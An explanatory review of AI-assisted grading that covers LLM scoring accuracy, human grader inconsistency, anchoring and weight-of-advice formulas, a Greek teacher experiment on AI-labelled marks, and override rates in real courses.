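# AI grading assistants and the human grader's judgment

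## How AI-assisted grading works and what the human grader adds

In AI-assisted grading, an artificial intelligence system proposes marks for student work, and a teacher or teaching assistant accepts or changes them. Automatic essay scoring goes back to Project Essay Grade in 1966, which predicted marks from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Later systems learned from essays people had already scored and often struggled with a new genre, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. Current assistants mostly rely on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can score an answer from written instructions without marked examples.

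The human grader who reviews the model's score is supposed to catch its errors and take responsibility for the grade. How much the grader adds depends on when they see the score, how good it is, and how reliably they would have marked without it.

### The path of one script

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) describes the whole process for a midterm exam in computer graphics at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The lecturer covered the students' names, scanned the answer pages of sixty handwritten papers and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with three files. These contained the rubric for awarding marks, rules for difficult handwriting and ambiguous answers, and the required output format. For each paper, the system returned marks, written comments and, where its rules required one, a flag for human attention. Grading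 the class took about 45 minutes.

These marks were suggested scores, which an AI system proposes before a person settles the grade. AlGhamdi read every grade report, looked at the flags and spot-checked at least one paper for each type of question before entering anything in the university's records. Students then received the report with a scan of their paper. They had at least five working days to object, and could demand a full regrade by hand without giving a reason. Reading a report is still a weaker check than rereading the student's paper. The report contains the model's account of the answer, so a reviewer who reads only the report will miss whatever the model misread.

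Some grading software makes human review a formal step. *OASIS* (2026) describes a platform where each score stays "pending" until an evaluator accepts or overrides it. The platform records both the machine's suggestion and the evaluator's decision. Evaluators can also accept high-confidence scores in bulk.

A person can enter this process at different points, and the choice affects what anyone can later know about the grade. In blind-first grading, the teacher marks the answer before seeing the AI's proposed mark. Suppose the teacher, reading alone, would give an answer 11 out of 20, and the model proposes 14. The 11 is already on record when the 14 appears, so the three-mark gap is visible. The teaching assistants in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a study of AI-drafted feedback in a university course, worked in a similar order. They finished grading before any draft comment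 appeared, because their instructors worried about over-reliance.

In suggestion-first grading, the teacher sees the AI's 14 on the screen while reading and may never arrive at the 11. In a third arrangement, the teacher opens only the scripts that the system flags. The 14 looks unremarkable, so the system doesn't flag it, and it becomes the student's final mark although nobody has read the answer. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (2026) proposes a version of this for large courses, in which the model reviews every report and the instructor concentrates on those where the model had trouble verifying the evidence. How much work this saves depends on the flagging rule. AlGhamdi's system flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mainly because its rules covered any total within two marks of a grade boundary.

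Anchoring is the shift of a numerical judgment towards a number seen beforehand, by more than that number's information justifies. A teacher who awards 13 merely because the model suggested 14 has anchored, whereas one who rereads the answer after seeing the 14, finds a valid point they had missed and awards 12 has used the suggestion properly. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, the model's comment might credit a definition that the student never wrote, and the teacher lets the 14 stand despite having the script open. Rubber-stamping is approving the score without checking it against the work. Extra time might prevent rubber-stamping, but a careful teacher with plenty of time can still anchor.

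### What the person contributes

The human grader's most basic contribution is to read the work. AlGhamdi compared the model's marks with marks given by hand and found that seven of the model's marks were wrong. The model had given credit for keywords where the student showed no grasp of the concept, misread a crossed-out multiple-choice answer and misinterpreted a drawing. Anyone who knew the subject and looked at the page could have seen these errors, though teachers do not always correct wrong scores even when they look.

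Rubrics also need interpretation, because no marking scheme foresees every answer. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes human graders calibrating on sample answers, revising the rubric when an unexpected pattern turns up, comparing borderline cases with one another and auditing the totals. A simple AI grader marks each answer separately, without access to its earlier decisions. More elaborate systems now try to imitate the human routine.

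A teacher may also know that a student was ill or has worked hard after a bad start. People disagree about whether this knowledge should affect a mark, and it can distort grading as well as inform it. There is less dispute that somebody has to answer for the grade, explain it to the student and defend it on appeal. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants* leaves that responsibility with the instructor. A teacher can take responsibility for a grade just by signing it, but the grade reflects the teacher's own interpretation of the student's work only if the teacher reads it.

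### How accurate the suggested scores are

Studies usually test an AI grader by comparing its marks with human marks for the same work. The most familiar statistic is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores any constant difference between them, so a model that gave every script ten marks fewer than the teacher did would still correlate perfectly with the teacher. Systematic bias measures the average difference, calculated as the model's mark minus the human mark. In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), three models graded the same 3,041 student answers, and their correlations with the instructors' grades were all between 0.79 and 0.82. But on average, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 0.55 points lower than the instructors, Qwen-flash marked 1.28 points higher, and Gemini-2.5-flash-lite marked almost exactly the same.

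Essay researchers prefer quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on the marks themselves and penalises large gaps far more than small ones. On a scale with K levels, a pair of marks i and j carries the penalty

w = (i − j)² / (K − 1)².

On a six-point scale, the penalty is therefore 1/25 for a gap of one point and 9/25 for a gap of three. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total penalty to the total expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each mark. It equals 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. Testing programmes generally regard values above 0.70 as acceptable for automated scoring and above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026).

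By these measures the record is mixed. Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published between January 2022 and August 2025 and found agreement mostly between 0.30 and 0.80, whether the studies reported kappa or correlation. That range excludes extremes as low as −0.10 and as high as 0.97. They did not compute an average because the studies differed too much in what they reported. The range also partly reflects older models, since the studies most often used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

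Newer models do better, though not uniformly. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested 22 models on American school essays with a six-point scale. None of the 18 open-weight models, which a school could run on its own machines, reached 0.70; the best scored 0.604. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.748, about the same as the 0.745 that human raters achieve with each other on this collection. But the model's score is based on only fifty essays, and its margin of error runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

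All 18 open-weight models also bunched their marks in the middle of the scale. On average, they gave 4.0 to essays that people had given the top mark of 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had given a 1. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found the same compression in 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Their three models overmarked work below 50 per cent by nearly twelve points and undermarked first-class work by about as much. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent, so a second model is a poor substitute for a second human marker. Agreement with human markers also varied by university. With the same models and basic prompts, the best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

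AlGhamdi's result looks far better than any of these. On twenty papers, the correlation between Claude Code's marks and the lecturer's was 0.97, and the model's totals were on average 0.68 marks too high out of 20. This is good evidence that a current system can rank short, structured exam papers well. It is weaker evidence of accuracy in general, because the study's author was the only human grader and computed the statistics after comparing the two sets of marks and revising eighteen of them. Agreement also varied by question. Kappa was 0.98 on multiple choice, but 0.26 and 0.15 on two questions that asked students to analyse a piece of misleading advice. Even the small bias in the totals could matter in a class where many students scored near the pass mark of 10.

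In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, November 2026), seven models marked real student projects that teaching assistants had already graded, on rubric items worth 100 points in total. Every model gave lower marks than the teaching assistants did, and most models marked more than twenty points lower.

| Model | Average difference from teaching assistants (points out of 100) | Correlation with teaching assistants |
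|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Claude Opus 5.5's ranking of the projects was the closest to the assistants', but it marked them 41 points lower. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, since the models used a slightly altered rubric and had no record of whether the students' code ran. Harsh marking also did not guarantee that a grader would notice errors. Alexander planted faults in a finished, model-written project that the seven graders had given 95 per cent on average, and a false headline result lowered that average only to 92.

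Whether an AI grader is strict or lenient depends on the model and the task, and can change with a single sentence in the instructions. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) put a short "strict grader" instruction, which forbade partial credit for code that did not run, at the start of an otherwise good prompt. On a computer vision exam, it pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models out of the usable range, and three of them awarded almost no marks. On a machine learning exam, the same instruction improved seven of the 17, because those models had been too generous without it. The leading commercial models were less affected, although GPT-5.5's average error on the computer vision exam still rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks out of 35. A department that checks a grading assistant on one assignment therefore learns rather little about how it will perform on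 the next.

### How reliable graders are without AI

All these figures treat the human mark as the standard, but human marks are inconsistent. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to grade introductory Java assignments with a shared rubric, in groups of four who all marked the same work. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Even tentative conclusions require an alpha above 0.667. The groups averaged 0.2 on whether the code was correct and less than 0.1 on its elegance, readability and documentation. The researchers also included one assignment twice, and of the 22 graders who didn't notice, only one gave it the same grades both times.

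*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) traces evidence of inconsistent grading back to Starch and Elliott, who showed in 1912 and 1913 that teachers grading identical exams gave marks that differed by dozens of points. The same review cites British clinical exams for physicians, where the examiner's severity alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five markers barely agreed on how to rank the same physics essays, with an average rank correlation of 0.054.

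Human graders agree much more closely on some tasks. On short questions about Linux commands, their marks had a correlation of 0.95 in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026). Agreement fell between these extremes on the computer vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, where two people independently marked each of 570 students and differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The best AI configuration came within 1.64 marks of the pair's average. That comparison favors the AI because averaging two graders' marks cancels part of their noise, but the model also beat a single human grader in a test that allowed for this.

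Knowing the student can also affect a mark. In the halo effect, a general impression of a person influences the judgment of a particular piece of their work. In *Considerate, Unfair, or Just Fatigued?* (Gurung, Botelho and colleagues, 2022), nine mathematics teachers regraded their own students' answers with the names removed. Agreement with their earlier marks ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.74. Marks were 0.16 higher on a scale from 0 to 4 when the teachers knew the student, but with so few teachers this difference could be due to chance. Some of the inconsistency would probably have appeared with the names left on, given how Messer's graders did on their duplicate. The interviews give clearer evidence, because the teachers said they considered the student's context, and several used marks to reward effort or encourage a struggling student. A human grader's personal knowledge of students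 is therefore also a source of unequal treatment, and only one teacher intended to grade anonymously from then on.

The order in which work is graded can also affect marks. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li analysed records from a large American university that uses the Canvas teaching platform. Work graded later received lower marks, more negative comments and more complaints from students, which suggests that the grading got worse as well as stricter. Canvas sorts submissions by surname, so students at the end of the alphabet were at a disadvantage. When graders worked from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet were at a disadvantage instead. Fatigue is an obvious possible cause, though comparing each script with earlier ones could produce a similar drift.

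When a teacher and a model disagree, the disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. In Rangel and Davalos's essays, human marks tracked length much more closely than the models' marks did. The models may have missed the fuller argument of a longer essay, or the raters may have rewarded length itself. Studies and audits need a reference mark they can take as correct. For open-ended work, that mark is more reliable when it comes from several independent expert readers, and some courses already send borderline scripts to another reader for the same reason. AlGhamdi had no such panel. After comparing the two sets of marks, the lecturer overruled the model seven times but also raised eight human marks to match the model's. Those eight changes may have corrected human mistakes, or the lecturer may have been swayed by seeing the model's marks, and there is no way to tell without another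 reader.

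## How far a suggested score shifts a teacher's own mark

Suppose a teacher who would have given an answer 11 out of 20 sees a suggested score of 14 and settles on 13. The two-mark shift may be justified, because a competent assistant's score is evidence about the answer, and ignoring it would make the teacher's marking less accurate. Only the unjustified part of the shift is anchoring, so measuring anchoring requires an estimate of how far a sensible teacher would move.

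### How much weight the suggestion deserves

Let h be the first mark, a the suggested score, and w the fraction of the distance between them that the teacher moves. The final mark is then

h + w(a − h).

Experimenters call the fraction of the gap that a teacher moves from their first mark toward the suggested score the "weight of advice". The weight is 0 if the teacher keeps the first mark and 1 if they adopt the suggestion. A teacher who goes from 11 to 13 after seeing a suggested score of 14 has moved two of the three marks, so the weight is two-thirds.

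Suppose that neither grader is lenient or severe on average, and that their errors are unrelated. Write σh for the typical size of the human's error and σa for the AI's (strictly, the standard deviation of each one's distance from the reference mark). The squared error of the final mark is then, on average,

(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa²,

which is smallest when

w = σh² / (σh² + σa²).

The human's error is in the numerator because advice helps a grader more when the grader's own marks are noisy. If the typical error is 1.0 mark for the teacher and 0.8 for the AI, the best weight for the AI's mark is 1 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.61. The teacher in the example should then move to about 12.8, and the final mark has a typical error of 0.62, lower than either grader's alone. The exact weight matters little here, since a plain average of the two marks has an error of 0.64.

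Exam boards have long known that combining independent marks helps. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), by England's school exam regulator, Ofqual, describes a 1964 experiment in which four biology teachers marked essay answers from 290 scripts. The teachers' marks correlated with one another at 0.64 on average, while the averages of pairs of teachers correlated at 0.84. The review also notes that Cresswell showed in 1983 that adding two examiners' marks rarely gives the most reliable total, as the formula would predict whenever one examiner is more accurate than the other. More recent studies found much smaller gains from double marking, which Ofqual suggests may be due to changes in the exams.

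The formula suits small differences better than large ones. With typical errors of 1.0 and 0.8, a gap of three marks or more should occur by chance in only about one script in fifty. A gap that large probably means that one of the marks reflects a misreading or an oversight, and averaging the two would then give the wrong mark whichever was right. Massey and Foulkes made this argument about exam marking in 1994, according to Vidal Rodeiro's *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007). Rereading the answer is better than averaging in such cases.

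### Shared errors and biased suggestions

Teachers and language models may both over-reward a fluent answer with little in it. When they do, the AI's agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because it repeats the teacher's error instead of checking it. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (σh² − ρσhσa) / (σh² + σa² − 2ρσhσa).

The table below applies this formula to a teacher whose typical error when marking alone is 1.0. The last column gives the result if the teacher always uses the weight of 0.61 from the simple case.

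| Suggested scores | Best weight on the AI | Typical error at the best weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error 0.8, unrelated to the teacher's | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Error 0.8, correlation 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Error 0.8, correlation 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Error 2.0, correlation 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Error 0.8, unrelated, but 2 marks too low on average | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.37 |

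The more errors the teacher and the AI share, the more weight the best average gives to the more accurate grader, and the less averaging helps. When their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the teacher's mark adds nothing to the average, although the teacher may still catch a gross misreading. When the AI is much less accurate than the teacher and makes many of the same errors, the teacher should ignore its score. In that case, a teacher who knew both error sizes but assumed the errors were unrelated would give the AI a weight of 0.2 and end up with a typical error of 1.06, slightly worse than marking alone.

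Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that extra information never harms an ideally rational decision-maker, but that even an informative AI signal can worsen the decisions of someone who neglects correlation. In a similar model, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that overlap between the worker's evidence and the AI's raises the capability the AI needs for the pair to outperform the worker alone, and lowers the capability at which the AI alone outperforms the pair.

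Evidence from radiology suggests that experts do make this mistake. In a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also failed to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own, so an expert can undervalue an AI in general and still count shared evidence twice.

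Bias causes a different problem. In the last row of the table, the AI orders scripts well but marks them two points too low, and a teacher who weights its suggestions by their apparent consistency does worse than a teacher without it. A teacher who knows about the bias can add two marks to every suggestion and go back to a weight of 0.61. But the bias changes with the model, the assignment and the set-up. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, AI marks for essays averaged about 14 points below the human mean, and giving the model five marked examples cut the difference to 2.3. Few teachers will know the figures for their own course, so even a perfectly rational teacher would often have to guess the right weight.

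### When following advice counts as anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman showed people a spin of a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the 10 gave an average estimate of 25 per cent, and people who saw the 65 gave 45 per cent. The wheel appeared random, so any influence its number had on the estimates was a bias.

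Unlike the number on the wheel, an AI's answer can be informative. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that researchers often apply the word "anchoring" to people who are using information they have good reason to trust. Following such advice can be rational even when it turns out to be wrong.

Collins's main example is Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Deciding Fast and Slow*. They define anchoring with a version of Bayes' rule, a rule for combining evidence. Their model multiplies the odds suggested by a person's own reading of the case by the odds suggested by the AI's answer, with the latter raised to a power β. This leaves aside what the person believed beforehand. A β of 1 gives the AI's answer its proper weight, and any higher value counts as anchoring.

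Suppose a worker believes that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, odds of about 5.7 to 1. The AI predicts that a student will pass, but the worker's own reading makes a fail 90 per cent likely, or 9 to 1. With β at 1, the worker predicts a fail, because 9 is greater than 5.7. With β at 2, the AI's odds are squared to about 32 to 1, and the worker predicts a pass. The theory therefore distinguishes anchoring from sensible deference quite clearly, but the experiment could not, because it observed only whether people agreed with the AI.

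Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85 per cent accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match. The workers then judged 36 test cases, seeing the AI's prediction before answering each one. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions, which lowered the AI's accuracy in the test to 58.3 per cent. On these reversed predictions, workers disagreed with the AI 48 per cent of the time when given 10 seconds per case and 67 per cent when given 25.

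Rastogi and colleagues take this as evidence that time reduces anchoring. They argue that people start from the AI's answer and move away from it gradually, so they stop too soon when rushed. Collins points out that the workers may instead have deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to, and more time would have given them a better chance of finding one. A worker who believed the researchers' figure of 85 per cent for the AI's accuracy should have overruled it only when more than 85 per cent sure of the opposite answer. The statistical evidence is also thin. Disagreement rose by about one percentage point per extra second, with a range of uncertainty from 0.1 to 1.8, and Collins notes that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

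A second experiment by the same team included people who worked without the AI. These people did better than the assisted groups when the AI was wrong, which the team took as a sign of anchoring. But Collins observes that the assisted groups did markedly better when the AI was right, and that overall accuracy was much the same in every group. People who follow an adviser's good answers will sometimes follow a bad one too, unless they can tell the two apart.

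Collins is right that agreement with a wrong answer does not establish anchoring, but the results do not rule it out either, since workers with β at 1 and misplaced trust would behave much like workers with β above 1. Collins also claims more broadly that people give algorithms too little weight more often than too much. In a forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, for example, participants who could change ten of a model's forecasts made them less accurate. A review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, but this could be because they rejected good advice or because they accepted bad advice. The forecasting evidence comes from a task where the algorithm was the better judge. A grading assistant may not be a better judge than the teacher, and a teacher could distrust it in general but still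 miss its worst errors.

### Second markers who can see the first mark

Exam boards sometimes have scripts marked again and can hide the first examiner's mark or leave it visible, which gives grading research an advantage over most experiments on advice. In Murphy (1979), *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half with the original marks and comments removed. How closely the examiners agreed differed considerably between the two halves, but the halves contained different scripts, which left some doubt about the cause.

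Vidal Rodeiro avoided that problem with exams that pupils in England take at about sixteen. In each subject, two senior examiners marked the same 200 scripts. Each saw the original marks and comments on half of the scripts, and the other examiner saw them on the other half. In Classical Greek, marked out of 60, their marks differed from the original by an average of 1.97 when they could not see it and 0.67 when they could. In English, marked out of 40, the average differences were 5.64 and 1.84. The examiners gave exactly the original English mark to 3 per cent of scripts when they could not see it and 36 per cent when they could. Marking was no faster with the comments visible, so the examiners were probably not just copying.

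In both subjects, the gap between the examiners' marks shrank by about two-thirds when the senior examiners could see the first mark. This is roughly equivalent to giving the first mark a weight of two-thirds, which looks like too much, since the formula gives a weight of one-half to an equally reliable colleague whose errors are independent. The senior examiners also seem to have abandoned their own standard. When marking blind, they gave the English scripts an average of 25.3 marks, about three more than the original examiners, but when they could see the original marks, their average was only 0.65 above the original examiners' average.

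The visible scripts carried comments as well as marks, though. Vidal Rodeiro suggests that examiners may be unable to resist an earlier judgment, or that they may see why the first examiner gave the mark and reasonably accept it. A comment could help the second examiner notice a good point they would otherwise have overlooked, but it could also distract them from something the first examiner had missed.

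Closer agreement is only an improvement if the marks also become more accurate. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) tested this by comparing examiners' marks with those of a senior examiner who worked independently. Different examiners marked the same 100 scripts in each subject, some alone and some with a partner's marks and comments visible. When examiners worked alone, averaging two marks instead of using one reduced the mean distance from the senior examiner's mark from 3.9 to 3.1 in English (marked out of 54) and from 5.2 to 4.5 in Business Studies (marked out of 55). When the second examiner had seen the first's marks, averaging reduced the distance only from 3.8 to 3.4 in English, and in Business Studies it stayed at 6.3.

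Averaging two examiners' marks cancels their unrelated errors, but fewer of their errors are unrelated when the second examiner has moved towards the first. That probably explains part of the result. But the Business Studies examiners who could see a partner's marks were also more lenient as a group than those who worked alone, and averaging two lenient marks does not remove the leniency. A single senior examiner is also an imperfect standard. Fearnley tried several ways of defining the true mark, and the resulting marks differed significantly in both subjects.

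These studies are the best available evidence on the general effect of seeing another mark while grading. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the second examiners knew the marks came from trained colleagues, and teachers may trust software more or less than they trust a colleague.

### The experiment with Greek teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) studied that difference directly in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, using an online survey of 1,339 practising teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one five-part exercise in their own subject, a list of which parts were right and which were wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10. They then entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

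The researchers had chosen the suggested mark of 5, and it was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too low. For others, only one part was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too high. The survey software also randomly assigned each teacher to read that either a colleague or an AI grading system had given the mark. Teachers in the same subject and case therefore saw the same work with the same wrong mark, and only the stated source of the mark differed.

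The main outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark, in either direction. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| The wrong mark | Average gap, colleague label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
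| Too lenient: 5 instead of 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the difference was 0.300, or 22 per cent of the colleague group's gap from the fair mark. Without the adjustment, it was 0.200, or 14 per cent. Such adjustment is standard and can make an estimate more precise, but here it also increases the estimated effect by half, so the widely reported 22 per cent is less certain than the existence of some effect.

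When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh case. The separate results therefore do not establish that the label's effect depends on whether the mark is too harsh or too lenient. Goulas and colleagues base that claim on an analysis that combines the two cases, in which the difference between them was statistically significant.

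The experiment also grew after it was registered. In the registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. The registration mentions different scenarios but doesn't divide errors into harsh and lenient. It also proposed to measure how close teachers stayed to the first grader's mark, whereas the published study measures how close they came to the fair mark. For any mark between those two, moving closer to one means moving equally far from the other, so the change of measure matters less than the division into harsh and lenient errors, which produced the main result.

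In the harsh case, the researchers also looked for groups of teachers whom the label especially affected. The estimated effect was 0.463 among teachers under 51, 0.442 among those with a postgraduate degree, 0.533 among humanities teachers and 0.486 among those who rated their own technological skills highly, and all four estimates were statistically significant. The estimates were small and not statistically significant for older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident in their technological skills.

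An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when there is no reliable difference between the groups. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* nevertheless presents the result as showing that confident users of technology are worse at supervising it. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that some of the intervals overlap, including those for age, and advise caution about the comparisons, so a school would have little basis for choosing its reviewers by age or degree.

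### Why the label mattered

Both groups of teachers in the Greek experiment graded the work with a suggested score, so the study measures the effect of changing the label but not the total effect of seeing a score. Both groups missed the fair mark by more than a point on average, although the checklist made it easy to work out. Anchoring on the 5 would produce such gaps, but so would a general reluctance to give very high or very low marks. Earlier in the survey, the teachers graded a sample exercise without a suggestion, but the researchers used it to gauge each teacher's leniency, not as a comparison for the main task.

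The missing group also leaves two possible explanations for the label result. The AI label may have made teachers more willing to accept a harsh mark, or the colleague label may have made them more willing to correct one. Teachers might react more strongly when they think a colleague has treated a student unfairly than when they think a program has made an error.

Goulas and colleagues favour the explanation that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. After grading, the teachers rated the grader who had given the 5 on ability, fairness, intentions, responsibility and whether the reasoning made sense. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For ability, they multiplied the change in the rating when the label says AI by the association between that rating and the teacher's gap from the fair mark. In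 the harsh case, the product was 0.218, about 73 per cent of the total effect. According to the paper, the AI label made the grader seem more competent, and teachers who saw more competence left more of the error in place.

That explanation conflicts with the same paper's report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case. The first quantity should then be negative. Because the product of the two quantities is positive (0.218), the second would have to be negative too. That would mean teachers who thought more highly of the grader came closer to the fair mark, which is the opposite of deference. The statistical adjustments could have reversed the sign of the first quantity, but random assignment makes this unlikely, and the paper's main text does not reconcile the two statements.

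The paper's results give another reason to doubt Megalokonomou's explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper supports this explanation by noting that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, but by a smaller margin when the error was harsh. However, it also reports that teachers' opinions of the AI did not change with the direction of the error, whereas their opinions of the human colleague did. The gap therefore seems to have shrunk because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague, not because they thought more of a strict AI. This fits the possibility that the teachers were correcting a colleague they disapproved of.

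The timing of the ratings adds another uncertainty. The researchers asked for them after the grading so that the questions would not influence the marks. But as the news site Silicon Canals notes, a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a reason to think well of whoever gave it. The ratings may partly be justifications for the decision. Goulas and colleagues call their mediation results suggestive because an unmeasured trait could affect both the ratings and the marks. Ability accounts for 73 per cent of the effect and responsibility for 47 per cent, which add up to more than 100 per cent because the two ratings overlap.

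Teachers' attitudes to AI may be a poor guide to what they do. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the most surprising finding was the gap between the teachers' opinions of AI and their behaviour. The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5. A department therefore cannot assume that sceptical teachers will check an assistant's marks carefully.

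The task was also much easier than real grading. Somebody else had already judged each part right or wrong, so the teachers did not have to interpret anything. They marked a single exercise in a survey that typically took about seven minutes, with no pile of scripts and no deadline, and no student received the mark. This simplicity helps isolate the label's effect, because the difficulty of the work is unlikely to explain it. But 0.300 is not an estimate of what would happen in a classroom, where ambiguity and tiredness could make teachers rely on the AI more, while a real student's interests could make them more careful. Teachers who use an assistant for weeks would also learn something about how it tends to mark, which they could not learn from one exercise.

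Two later trials could fill some of these gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a trial on explanations whose plan includes teachers who see no AI suggestion. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a trial closer to ordinary grading, which planned to give 3,000 teachers one real handwritten script each. A thousand would mark it without AI, a thousand with an ordinary chatbot, and a thousand with an assistant trained to give either consistently "fair" or consistently "harsh" guidance. The trial would also vary the student's name on the script to test whether AI reduces or increases any bias linked to the name.

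The trial's registered dates are January to July 2026, but the registry contains no results, and in August Monash Business School still described research on AI and teachers' biases as a future project. If the trial goes ahead as planned, it could show how much access to an AI assistant changes marks compared with grading alone, and whether a severe assistant makes teachers more severe. It doesn't include a lenient assistant, so it could not confirm that teachers accept harsh errors from AI more readily than generous ones.

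## How often graders accept, edit or reject AI suggestions in real courses

When teachers use grading assistants in their ordinary work, rather than in experiments like the Greek survey, the software usually logs which suggestions they keep and which they change. The simplest summary of this log is the override rate, the share of cases in which the final mark differs from the suggested score.

Reported rates of overriding AI suggestions vary widely. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Studitory, an Australian exam-preparation site, overrode 92 of 3,166 AI marks, or 2.9 per cent, between 31 January and 7 March 2026. In *CoGrader* (2025), twelve instructors who tried a research prototype on student project reports changed or rejected 64 per cent of the AI's scores and comments.

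The settings probably explain much of this gap. The instructors were in a study and had only a few reports to grade, and nine of the twelve said they had checked most of the facts the AI cited against the reports. Studitory produces practice marks without a person reviewing each answer, so an unchanged mark may be one that nobody looked at. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the log whether users agreed with a mark or simply left it alone.

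There is some reason to suspect the second. In a separate test on 37 questions, a direct prompt to GPT-5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.64 with a human tutor, and Studitory's system agreed with the tutor less closely. It gave 1 mark out of 4 to an answer the tutor considered a model response, because its designers had set too strict a rule for questions beginning with "discuss". The tutor worked under time pressure and also made some mistakes, but a reviewer with similar standards would probably have changed more than 3 per cent of the marks.

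### The FeedbackWriter trial

The most detailed record comes from a randomised trial in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in early 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each student wrote two essays applying economic concepts to real events, and submitted a first and a revised draft of each. The teaching assistants marked the drafts against a rubric of about 35 yes-or-no items, such as whether the student had identified almond milk and oat milk as substitutes in consumption.

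For each rubric item, the trial's software, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to highlight the relevant sentences, judge whether the essay met the requirement and draft a comment. The grader could reverse the judgment, and could insert, edit or ignore the comment. The software also offered comments that instructors had saved from earlier semesters.

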